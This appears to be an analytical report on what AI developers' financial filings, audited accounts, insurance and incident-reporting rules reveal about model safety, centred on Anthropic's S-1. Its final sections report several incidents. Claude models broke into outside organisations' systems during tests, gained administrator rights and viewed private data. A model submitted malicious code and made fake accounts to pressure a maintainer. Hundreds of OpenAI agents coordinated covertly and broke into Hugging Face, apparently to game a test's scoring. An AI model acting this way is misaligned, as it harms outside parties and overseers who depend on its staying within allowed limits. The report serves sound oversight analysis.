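Some of this language is close to standard text. In its report for 2023, Meta listed harmful content, accuracy, misinformation, bias, discrimination, toxicity, defamation, privacy, cybersecurity and export controls among the risks of its AI work. A little over two years after Meta filed that report, SpaceX used nearly the same list in much the same order. It added a few items, such as sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Because the list fits both developers so well, readers can learn little from it about either company's models. None of the three older companies seems to have warned of human extinction, since Mills called Anthropic the first company in modern history to use such existential terms.

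The size of these groups explains part of the difference. The table compares a hypothetical $1 billion loss from a faulty model, in damages and lost sales, with each company's annual revenue.

| Company | Year | Revenue | A $1 billion loss as a share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | 2025 | $403 billion | 0.2% |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | $282 billion | 0.4% |
| Meta | 2025 | $201 billion | 0.5% |
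| SpaceX | 2025 | $18.7 billion | 5% |
| Zhipu | 2024 | About $43 million | About 23 times revenue |
| MiniMax | 2024 | $31 million | About 33 times revenue |

The accident is equally bad for the public in every row, but Alphabet could treat it as a minor expense, while it would bankrupt MiniMax. Materiality depends on the whole company that sells the shares, not the unit that trains the model. If Google DeepMind were listed separately, a six-month delay to its next Gemini model might be the most important fact in its annual report. In Alphabet's report, the same delay would compete for space with search advertising, YouTube and antitrust cases.

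The accounts are hard to use for the same reason. Alphabet does not publish separate results for Google DeepMind, and it includes the cost of developing its general AI models in a line for group-wide activities. Neither Meta nor Microsoft reports AI as a separate business. SpaceX does, so readers can see how much its AI business loses.

An AI risk can be material even to a large group. A model that drove users away from Google's search engine would threaten Alphabet's main source of income, and a scandal can spread through a group, as Starlink's experience in Brazil shows. But these are risks to the group's revenue. Under this reasoning, a model that helped a terrorist but didn't drive away advertisers could still be immaterial, at least until courts or lawmakers made the group pay.

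### How common AI warnings have become

Many companies that don't develop AI now warn about it too. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US-listed companies for words such as "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% in reports for 2020 to 43% in reports for 2024. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of the large companies in the S&P 500 index disclosed a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023.

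Much of the growth came from companies that do not present AI as part of their business. About 26% of all companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in their business descriptions, while only 7% did the reverse. A bank might list fraud using faked voices as a risk, or a publisher might list competition from chatbots, without building any AI models.

The warnings are usually short, averaging 2.7 sentences about AI risk per company in 2024. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also closely read 495 sentences from 50 companies. The 10 largest technology companies wrote 42% of them, or about 21 sentences each, compared with about nine each for 20 companies chosen at random. About 21 sentences is still very little for a group that includes some of the world's leading AI developers.

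Legal and competitive risks came up most often. The researchers also found growing attention to cyberattacks, fraud and technical failures, but judged that many disclosures were generic or said little about what the company was doing to address them. They counted the companies that mention AI, which is a weak guide to how much those companies reveal, because a company that adds one sentence about "evolving AI regulation" counts the same as one that describes a failed safety test.

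Earlier research gives some reason to expect this. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that companies often underreported climate and cybersecurity risks until regulators pressed them. Companies wrote more about cybersecurity after the SEC issued guidance on it, but researchers still disagree about whether the quality of disclosure improved. The SEC later adopted a specific cybersecurity rule in 2023.

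### Zhipu and MiniMax in Hong Kong

The two Chinese developers listed in Hong Kong a day apart in January 2026, and AI is their whole business, as it is for Anthropic. Hong Kong's listing rules require a prospectus to contain enough information for investors to make a properly informed assessment of the company. An investment bank acting as "sponsor" must check the company before it lists. The rules have no specific disclosure requirement for AI models, so here too the prospectuses discuss safety mainly as a risk to the business.

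Unlike the SEC, Hong Kong requires every listed company to publish a yearly report on environmental, social and governance matters, including product responsibility. The company must describe its policies on the health and safety of its products and on customers' privacy. It must also either give the share of products it recalled for safety reasons, the number of complaints it received and its procedures for checking quality, or explain why it has not.

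These measures suit a toy maker better than an AI developer. A toy maker can count the toys it takes back from shops, but the rules do not specify whether a developer must count it as a recall when it withdraws a chatbot, or quietly changes the chatbot's instructions after it gave someone dangerous advice. A developer could therefore repair serious faults every week and still report no recalls for the year.

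The standard for what the report must include is more promising, because it covers matters that are important enough to investors "and other stakeholders", which can include users and the public. This is close to the double materiality that the SEC's chair rejects. But the board decides which matters qualify, and the rules do not require an outside audit of its decisions. A developer could use the report to publish results of tests for dangerous abilities, but it is not required to.

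Chinese law gives both companies a different set of safety duties to describe. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the public in China must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Technical guidance issued in 2024 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Some of these risks, such as discrimination and privacy, would be familiar to any developer, but others concern political content, since the law requires outputs to uphold "core socialist values". A reference to compliance with safety rules in a Chinese prospectus may therefore mean mostly that the chatbot avoids forbidden subjects. Compliance does not show that anyone has tested whether the model would deceive its developer or help build a weapon.

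US sanctions are a more immediate threat to Zhipu's business. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which restricts the American technology it can buy, on the grounds that its research helped modernize China's military. Zhipu disputed the decision but had to address it in its prospectus because the company needs advanced chips to train its models. Outsiders can learn from this disclosure that the US government considers the company's work a security risk, but not whether Zhipu's models are safe.

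In MiniMax's best-known legal dispute, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued it for copyright infringement in California in September 2025, alleging that its video generator Hailuo copies their characters. Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in the first nine months of that year, so losing the case could damage the whole company. Another third came from apps in which users talk to AI companions. The US Federal Trade Commission is examining this kind of product at larger companies. If regulators restricted companion chatbots to protect children, MiniMax would have to tell its shareholders that a main source of income was at risk, whereas Meta could easily absorb the loss.

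## What can audited accounts show about safety?

A developer's yearly accounts are among the most reliable parts of its filing because an independent accounting firm has examined them, whereas the warnings in a prospectus are the company's own words. The accounts contain little about safety, because accounting rules do not require a company to report safety spending separately or to record an accident that has not happened. Readers can still use them to judge how badly a developer needs money, and so how strong its financial incentive is to release models quickly.

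### What the auditor checks

US auditors judge a company's accounts against the rules of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). They check samples of contracts, invoices and bank balances, and look for errors large enough to mislead investors. Their opinion covers the balance sheet, the statements of income and cash flow, and the notes that explain them.

The audit of the accounts does not cover risk factors, system cards or what executives claim about safety. In an annual report, the auditor must also read the rest of the text and object if something there clearly conflicts with the accounts. If a developer claimed to have doubled its research spending when the accounts showed a fall, the auditor should object. If it claimed that its latest model could not help anyone build a weapon, the accounts would contain nothing to check that claim against. Illinois will require outside audits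 of large developers' safety practices from 2028, but those are separate from the audit of the accounts.

The auditor's opinion also does not cover "adjusted" profits, which companies calculate by removing costs they consider unusual or misleading. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, the company's operating margin in the third quarter of 2026 was 15% on an adjusted basis and minus 3% under accounting rules. The adjusted figure excludes the cost of shares given to staff and about $2 billion of charges for matching donations.

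For a company of Anthropic's size, the auditor must describe any "critical audit matters", the parts of the accounts that required especially difficult judgments. The value of Anthropic's notes is a likely example, because small changes in assumptions can change it by billions of dollars. A model's safety could become a critical audit matter only if it affected the accounts, for example if an accident led to a large lawsuit.

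Anthropic's figures for 2026 are still unaudited, and an auditor's opinion on them will first appear in the annual report due in March 2027.

### Why safety spending is invisible

US accounting rules require a company to disclose its total research and development expense, but not to divide it by purpose. Salaries for researchers who test models for dangerous abilities and for those who make models better at coding go into the same total. Other safety costs may fall outside this total. The company might count staff who block abusive users as a cost of serving customers, and lawyers who review safety rules as an administrative cost.

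Suppose Anthropic had 300 safety staff in the first half of 2026, each costing $500,000 for those six months. They would have cost $150 million, or 0.9% of the company's $16.3 billion revenue. Dismissing all of them would have cut its operating costs of about $17 billion by less than 1%. Nobody could have spotted that change in the accounts, since quarterly revenue rose by $6.8 billion between the first and second quarters.

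Even the auditor might not insist on a correction if Anthropic put the whole cost of the same 300 people in the wrong line. When a company has no steady profit, many auditors use 0.5% to 1% of revenue as a rough threshold for a material error. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue only matches its third, its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion and the threshold will be between $250 million and $500 million. The 300 people would cost $300 million over the year, which could fall below that threshold.

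Computing power is a larger expense, but published figures for it conflict. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research in the first half of 2026 and another $2.4 billion on serving customers. Sacra's quarterly figures imply $8.9 billion for all computing and infrastructure in the same period. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the AI business, gives a ratio of computing costs to revenue that is consistent with Sacra's figures. Kahn's $9.7 billion probably also includes researchers' pay and other research costs. If so, the 300 safety staff would account for about 1.5% of it.

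Anthropic said that safety took about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July. If that week was typical of the first half of the year, safety research used less than $540 million of computing in that period. This rough upper limit is 6% of Sacra's figure for all computing, which includes serving customers as well as research. It depends on a percentage that Anthropic chose to publish and that its auditor has not checked.

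A rule requiring developers to report safety spending would first have to define it. Training a model not to invent facts makes it safer, but also easier to sell. A security team protects both model weights and ordinary customer records from theft. Without a shared definition, one developer could count all of this work and another none of it, so their totals would not be comparable. Facebook, now Meta, said in 2021 that it had spent more than $13 billion on "safety and security" since 2016. It chose the definition itself, and much of the work concerned harmful posts rather than AI models.

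None of the large listed developers appears to report safety spending as a separate line in its accounts, but an existing rule could require a company to disclose a figure. A listed company must disclose the significant expenses that are regularly reported to its top decision-maker for each part of the business. If Anthropic's chief executive regularly received a total for safety costs, and that total was significant, the company would have to publish it. But the company decides which internal reports its managers get.

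A coming FASB rule, ASU 2024-03, will add some detail by requiring companies to show how much of each main expense line went on employees' pay, on inventory, and on the gradual write-down of equipment and of assets such as patents. Companies that report by calendar year must first apply it in their annual reports for 2027, which appear in early 2028, and then in their quarterly reports.

The public will then be able to see what a developer pays its researchers in total, but not how much goes to safety researchers. Readers could estimate that amount by combining the total with other facts. For example, if a developer reports $4 billion of research pay and has 4,000 researchers, the average is $1 million each. If it has also published that 300 of them work on safety, their pay is probably around $300 million a year. The rule has no category for rented computing power, so a company need only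 describe it in words as part of its remaining expenses.

### When a lawsuit enters the accounts

A loss contingency is a possible future loss from something that has already happened, such as a lawsuit over a past injury. Accounting rules require a company to record the loss as an expense before it pays anything if the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate the amount. If its best estimate is a range in which no figure is more likely than another, it records the lowest figure in the range.

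| Situation | What the company does in its accounts |
| --- | --- |
| A loss is probable and the company can estimate it | Records it as an expense |
| A loss is probable but the company cannot estimate it | Describes it in the notes |
| A loss is reasonably possible, meaning more than remote but less than probable | Describes it, with an estimate or a statement that it cannot make one |
| A loss is remote | Usually nothing |
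| The harmful event has not happened | Records nothing |

"Probable" has no official percentage, but accountants often take it to mean a chance of at least 70%. The accounts can therefore leave out losses from a group of lawsuits even when the company will probably lose some of them. Suppose 20 families sue a developer over deaths they blame on its chatbot, and lawyers give each family a 30% chance of winning $20 million. The expected loss is $120 million. But if managers assess the suits one by one, no single loss is probable, so the company records nothing.

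Managers also have a reason to keep their descriptions vague. If a company recorded $100 million for one lawsuit, the other side's lawyers would see the figure and probably refuse to settle for less. Many companies therefore write that they cannot yet estimate the loss, which their auditors find hard to disprove early in a case.

SpaceX revealed more by setting aside $530 million for litigation over Grok's sexualized images and other disputes. Under these rules, recording an amount normally means that managers think a loss of at least that much is probable. The proposed class actions over the images could still cost SpaceX much more than it has recorded, or nothing.

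At a larger company, a lawsuit over a death may never appear in the accounts. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. Companies usually don't record a loss for such a suit when it is new, because the outcome is too uncertain. Microsoft could also omit the suit from the notes as immaterial, since even a $100 million verdict would be less than 0.04% of its annual revenue. The same verdict would be a greater financial burden for OpenAI, but its accounts are not public.

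A settlement removes most of the uncertainty about how much a lawsuit will cost a company. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, agreed to settle lawsuits by families who blamed the chatbots for harm to teenagers, including suicides. If Google agreed to pay, it had to record its share, but the amount would be hard to identify because the terms were confidential and Google's accounts combine many kinds of legal costs. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors was easier to see because it equaled about a third of the company's $4.6 billion revenue for 2025. But that dispute was about copyright, so the payment shows nothing about the dangers of Anthropic's models.

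A developer may not record losses from a catastrophe before it happens, however likely its managers think it is. Suppose they estimate a 1% chance that a model will cause $100 billion of damage next year. The expected loss is $1 billion, but the company records no loss because nothing has happened yet that could make it owe money. Under US rules, insurers likewise cannot record losses from next year's hurricanes, even though they can predict from experience that some will come.

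If the accident happened on December 30, the developer would have to consider it in that year's accounts. If it happened on January 5, before the accounts came out, the developer would describe it in a note but record any loss in the new year. The accounts would give no warning in either case, so a clean balance sheet is no evidence that a developer's models are safe.

### Anthropic's losses and cash

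Outsiders can learn more about a developer's need for money from its accounts. Anthropic's figures come from its first S-1 and the November 2 amendment, which added the third quarter.

| | First half of 2026 | First nine months of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | $33.2 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.7 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Main charge for revalued notes and similar instruments | $72.4 billion | $94.3 billion |
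| Net loss | $80.7 billion | $104.0 billion |
| Cash generated by operations | $3.9 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Cash and short-term investments at the end | $131.7 billion | $131.9 billion |

Most of the net loss comes from the notes whose value rose with Anthropic's shares. Suppose an investor lends a developer $1 billion through notes that the investor can exchange for 10 million shares. If the share price rises from $100 to $300, the notes are worth $3 billion, and the developer records a $2 billion loss.

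EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026) gives the net loss as $80.748 billion and attributes $72.4 billion of it to such changes in value. Parekh found another $8.8 billion of charges from agreements to issue notes. Without these two amounts, Anthropic would have made a profit of roughly $0.5 billion in the half-year, probably because of interest on its cash.

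*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, collects press figures that show a similar gap in OpenAI's accounts. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025 and a net loss of $60.4 billion. The difference probably came mainly from revaluing instruments that can turn into shares. Comparing the two companies' net losses would hide how much their operating losses differ relative to revenue. OpenAI's operating loss was larger than its $13.1 billion revenue, while Anthropic's was about 4% of revenue in the first half of 2026.

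The $80.7 billion loss would have been smaller if investors had valued Anthropic less highly, so it doesn't show that the company has to rush out models to survive. The operating figures are a better guide to that pressure, and they changed direction during the year. Parekh calculated that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, but 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, when it made an operating profit of $974 million. In the third quarter, computing costs rose to 58 cents per dollar of revenue and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million.

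### What the computing contracts imply

Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power are a stronger sign of pressure than its losses. Estimates of these commitments vary with what they include. Kahn counted at least $475 billion for cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion with leased chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) used a different total. The rough figure of $800 billion was right for the October filing but out of date by the time Anthropic sold its shares. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), the November 10 amendment listed $900.9 billion in total purchase and lease commitments, most of it for computing.

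Most of this amount is not on the balance sheet. A company does not generally record a debt for computing power that its supplier has yet to deliver, so these contracts appear mainly in the notes and in the managers' discussion of finances. Anthropic must pay for some of the capacity even if it does not need it. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, counted at least $121.3 billion of such commitments to Google, $110.0 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. The payments fall due only as the suppliers make the capacity available.

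Anthropic can easily pay the $70.7 billion it owes in the 12 months from September 30, 2026. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on that date, and its public offering raised about $92 billion more before the banks' fees, if the underwriters' option is included. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's revenue was running at $80 billion a year in October. At that rate, losing a fifth of its revenue during a six-month delay to a model would cost the company about $8 billion, less than 4% of the money available. The accounts do not support a claim that Anthropic must release any particular model in the coming year to pay its bills.

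The following years look harder. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the commitments by the end of 2030. After the first year's $70.7 billion, the rest averages about $117 billion a year, more than its annual revenue at October's rate. Kahn reports that Anthropic told investors it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments. The company therefore has a strong financial reason to keep its models ahead of competitors', even though it has plenty of cash now.

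Anthropic's customers have no similar obligation to it. About 80% of its revenue comes from usage-based charges, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, its contracts guaranteed $13.8 billion of future revenue, about a fifth of what it owed suppliers over the next 12 months.

Some evidence also suggests that revenue depends on how good the latest models are. Revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz linked the slowdown to customers' dislike of several Opus models and to OpenAI's impressive Astra, though customers may also use AI less in summer. Anthropic warned that delaying or withholding a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

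None of these figures shows that Anthropic has shortened a safety test. A developer may delay a release despite financial pressure, or release a dangerous model without such pressure because it wants to win. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its computing purchases around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile of possible growth, so that it can pay even if demand disappoints. If it has kept to that policy, a delay would threaten its finances less than its total commitments suggest. Anthropic might also resell unused capacity, as SpaceX does, if its contracts allow it.

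A "going concern" warning would be a clearer sign of distress. Managers and auditors must consider whether there is substantial doubt that a company can meet its obligations for the next year. A developer with such a warning would have an urgent reason to sell whatever model it had. Anthropic's cash makes a warning very unlikely in its next accounts, but a smaller developer could receive one after a single failed model.

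### Customers who break the rules

A developer that depends on one large customer might release a model early or weaken a safeguard to keep that customer. US accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that provides at least 10% of its revenue, though it need not name the customer in the accounts. Sacra reports that Anthropic had no such customer in the first nine months of 2026. Its five largest customers together provided about 25% of revenue, an average of $1.7 billion each.

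Losing one of these buyers would hurt the company but not threaten it, so the figures are little reason to think that a single buyer could dictate its safety decisions. The figures also don't show what the buyers want. A bank may ask for stricter safeguards, while a software company may complain that Claude refuses too many harmless requests.

A more useful figure in Sacra's profile is Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5% to 7% of its revenue over the same nine months. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Banning all of them would therefore cost Anthropic far more than employing the hypothetical 300 safety staff, at $225 million over nine months.

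This gives Anthropic a financial reason to enforce the rules less strictly. But "commercial terms" can cover matters such as reselling access without permission, so much of the money may be unrelated to dangerous use. The estimate also does not show how quickly Anthropic bans such customers. A falling percentage could mean that enforcement has improved or that the company is finding fewer violations.

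### Insurance

Insurers price risk, so the terms they offer a developer might show how dangerous they think its models are. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" and that insurers may lack the expertise to cover such an incident. If insurers do lack that expertise, their prices are a poor measure of the danger.

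Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic expects to pay more to insure its directors and officers. This insurance covers lawsuits against the company's leaders, and it normally costs more after a listing because shareholders gain new rights to sue. The higher price is therefore not evidence that Claude has become more dangerous.

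Gaps in insurance coverage are more informative. According to Sellers, Anthropic's insurance did not pay the whole copyright settlement. The company has also promised to cover certain losses for some customers without a limit, and it disclosed an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission. A company with uninsured risks has more reason to prevent accidents, at least up to the point where the damage would exceed everything it owns.

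Audited accounts contain little information about safety. Companies seldom report insurance premiums as a separate expense, and they cannot record a reserve for an uninsured accident that has not happened yet. They must describe many guarantees and similar promises even when a payment is unlikely, but a company that has promised unlimited cover often writes that it cannot estimate the most it might have to pay.

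### Pay tied to targets

The executive pay section of a filing can show what the board rewards, although the auditor's opinion does not cover that section. A revenue bonus gives a manager a personal reason to release a model sooner, while a safety bonus could give a reason to wait if the target is specific and the manager can lose money by missing it.

Microsoft provides an example from cybersecurity. After Chinese hackers broke into US officials' email accounts in 2023, a government review blamed avoidable errors by the company. From July 2024, Microsoft tied a third of the individual-performance part of its top executives' bonuses to their work on cybersecurity. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the previous year, and he received about $5.2 million instead of $10.7 million. Microsoft disclosed both changes to shareholders in its proxy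 statement. Nadella's total pay for that year still rose to about $79 million because most of it came in shares.

Shares matter even more at Anthropic, where each founder holds about 240 million, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. If Dario Amodei could earn a $1 million bonus for meeting a safety target, a 1% rise in the share price would still be worth 200 times as much to him. The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares weakens this incentive but leaves each with about $4 billion. A safety bonus in Anthropic's next annual report would show that the board had chosen a target, but it would be weak evidence that financial incentives were making the founders more cautious.

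## When something goes wrong, who must be told and how fast?

Annual and quarterly reports often appear months after the events they describe, but companies must report some accidents and attacks much sooner. An SEC rule covers cyberattacks on listed companies, while California, New York and the European Union have laws for AI developers that apply whether or not a company is listed. In 2026, however, several models broke into other organizations' computers without clearly triggering any of these rules.

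### Four sets of deadlines

| Rule | Events covered | Deadline | Who receives the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A material cybersecurity incident affecting the company's own systems or data | Four business days after the company judges it material | The public |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", usually one involving death or injury | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases |
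| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Nearly the same list as California's | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | A state office for AI |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A "serious incident" involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" under the law; two to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

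The shortest deadline does not always lead to the earliest report, because the deadlines start running at different moments. The SEC's four days begin only when the company decides that an incident is material. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, but the rule sets no number of days.

Suppose a listed developer learns on Monday, March 1, 2027, that someone has stolen its model weights. Under the EU code, it should report the theft by March 6. If its managers conclude on March 8 that the theft is material, its 8-K is due on March 12. California and New York would not require a report unless the theft led to someone's death or injury.

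The US Attorney General can delay an 8-K filing after determining that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days and can be extended. In April 2024, AT&T learned that hackers had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved two delays, and AT&T disclosed the theft 12 weeks after learning of it. The government might well want a similar delay if a foreign state stole the weights of a leading AI model.

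Only the 8-K goes directly to the public. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, although its Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized summaries every year starting in 2027. A developer could therefore report an accident on time without its customers and shareholders hearing about it for months.

### Whose computers the SEC's rule protects

Item 1.05, which the SEC adopted in 2023, relies on definitions in Item 106 of Regulation S-K. Item 106 defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorized occurrence "on or conducted through a registrant's information systems". A registrant is a company that files with the SEC. The occurrence must also jeopardize the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the company's systems or the information in them.

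The definition covers systems the company owns or uses, so an attack on a rented cloud server can count. If a model uses the developer's servers to break into a hospital, the attack is arguably "conducted through" the developer's systems. But the developer would not have to file an 8-K under Item 1.05 unless the attack also endangered its own systems or data. A listed company that owned the hospital would have to report the attack if it was material to that company's investors.

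Item 1.05 does not require a human attacker. The SEC explained when it adopted the item that an accidental occurrence could qualify even without confirmed malicious activity. A developer might therefore have to report that its own model had gained unauthorized access to its research computers, if the access was material.

The 8-K must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company. The company can leave out technical details that would hamper its response. After a theft of model weights, the developer would have to discuss lost sales or legal costs, but Item 1.05 does not require it to say what the thieves could do with the model.

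Item 106 also requires the company to describe in its yearly 10-K how it manages cybersecurity threats. The description must cover the board's oversight, the expertise of the managers responsible and any threats that have materially affected the business. Anthropic's first 10-K may therefore show how the company protects its model weights. Item 106 does not require Anthropic to describe how it keeps its models from attacking other organizations.

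### What the AI laws count as an incident

California's SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behavior in a test designed to produce such deception does not count.

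Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also play a specified role in the incident, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

These definitions leave out many events that a safety researcher would want to know about. If thieves steal a model's weights and nobody has yet been hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. The SEC's rule would probably cover the same theft at a listed developer, because the weights are among its most valuable property. The public could therefore learn of the theft from a disclosure meant for investors before the safety law required any report.

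New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, had a broader definition that included some thefts and control failures that had not yet hurt anyone. Amendments then brought its wording close to California's. New York's main addition is a shorter deadline, one-fifth as long as California's normal one.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
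- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The code of practice adds deadlines for a first report: two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Its examples of a breach include the theft of model weights, a model copying its own weights elsewhere, and cyberattacks. This makes the code the most likely of the four rules to cover a model that breaks into an outsider's computers, if the breach is serious. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The AI Act's duty to report still applies to all five.

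### Claude models that reached outside systems

Anthropic announced on July 30, 2026, that three of its models had gained access to the computers of three real organizations during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the tests connected to the internet, and the models treated the outside systems as part of the exercise.

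Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the incidents only after OpenAI disclosed a similar one. Anthropic found them by searching the records of about 141,000 test runs. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that the earliest of the three had happened in April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months.

Xinhua reports that two of the three organizations did not know about the access until Anthropic told them. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reports that Anthropic had not yet contacted one organization when it published its announcement. None of the rules in the table requires a developer to notify the organization its model has broken into.

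The first announcement was also incomplete. In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, Anthropic found test runs that its search had missed. In one, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also gained access to an outside system. Anthropic disclosed this fourth incident on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), about eight months after it happened. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million records. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. Anthropic found no other case as serious.

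Anthropic gave investors a more worrying description in its S-1 than it had given in July, when it said it had no evidence that the incidents exposed sensitive information. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the unauthorized sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In one, a preliminary version of a model gained administrator rights on an outside system, reached more passwords and other credentials, changed settings and looked at a person's private data.

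The fourth incident may explain the difference, because it also involved an early version of a model and Anthropic did not know about it in July. If so, the July statement reflected what the company knew at the time but gave the public too mild an impression. Anthropic also wrote in the S-1 that it had found no evidence of the models deliberately trying to escape human oversight or coordinating with each other. It had suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused some of the riskier training.

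Anthropic would probably not have had to file an 8-K if it had been listed in July, because the systems its models endangered belonged to other organizations and the known damage was small for a company of its size. SB 53 probably did not require a report either, since nobody was hurt and the models were apparently following instructions they had misunderstood rather than deceiving Anthropic. The EU code might have required one if the breaches counted as serious. EU authorities do not publish such reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic filed one.

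A shorter deadline would not have helped much in these cases, because most of the delay came before the developer discovered the incident, and every deadline in the table starts at discovery or later. Anthropic's broad search probably did more to inform the public than cutting the deadline from 15 days to three would have.

In another incident in July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute found no resulting harm, and Anthropic later called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty". SB 53's category for deception would not normally cover this incident, because the model deceived an outsider rather than its developer.

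### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. Anthropic said the intrusion did not affect its model weights, source code or users' conversations. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

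This event fits the SEC's definition much better than the Claude incidents, because someone got into systems Anthropic used and saw its information. But the duty to file 8-Ks did not apply to Anthropic until November 18, when its registration took effect. Even then, it would have had to file only if the intrusion was material. By Anthropic's account it probably was not, though a company must also consider damage to its reputation and customer relationships.

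The intrusion came while Anthropic was preparing to publish its S-1. If the intrusion had been material, omitting it could have exposed the company to claims under Section 11. A company must file an 8-K within days, but a prospectus must be accurate when it takes effect, so Anthropic had several weeks to investigate before the final version.

SB 53 did not apply because nobody took the model weights and nobody was injured. European privacy law may have required the fastest report. A company covered by it must generally tell a regulator within 72 hours of learning that outsiders have seen people's personal data, unless the exposure is unlikely to put those people at risk. Customers' contact details can be personal data, so a leak of email addresses can have a shorter reporting deadline than an AI accident that California considers critical.

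### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board OpenAI had not approved. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored, whereas Willison had earlier described the model as trying to get the test's solutions.

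OpenAI did not have to file an 8-K because it is private. Even if it had been listed, it might not have had to file, because the systems at risk belonged to Hugging Face. Hugging Face is also private, but if it had been listed, it might have had to report the break-in. When the victim is a listed company, the public may learn of a developer's accident from the victim's filing, but only if the victim notices the attack or hears about it.

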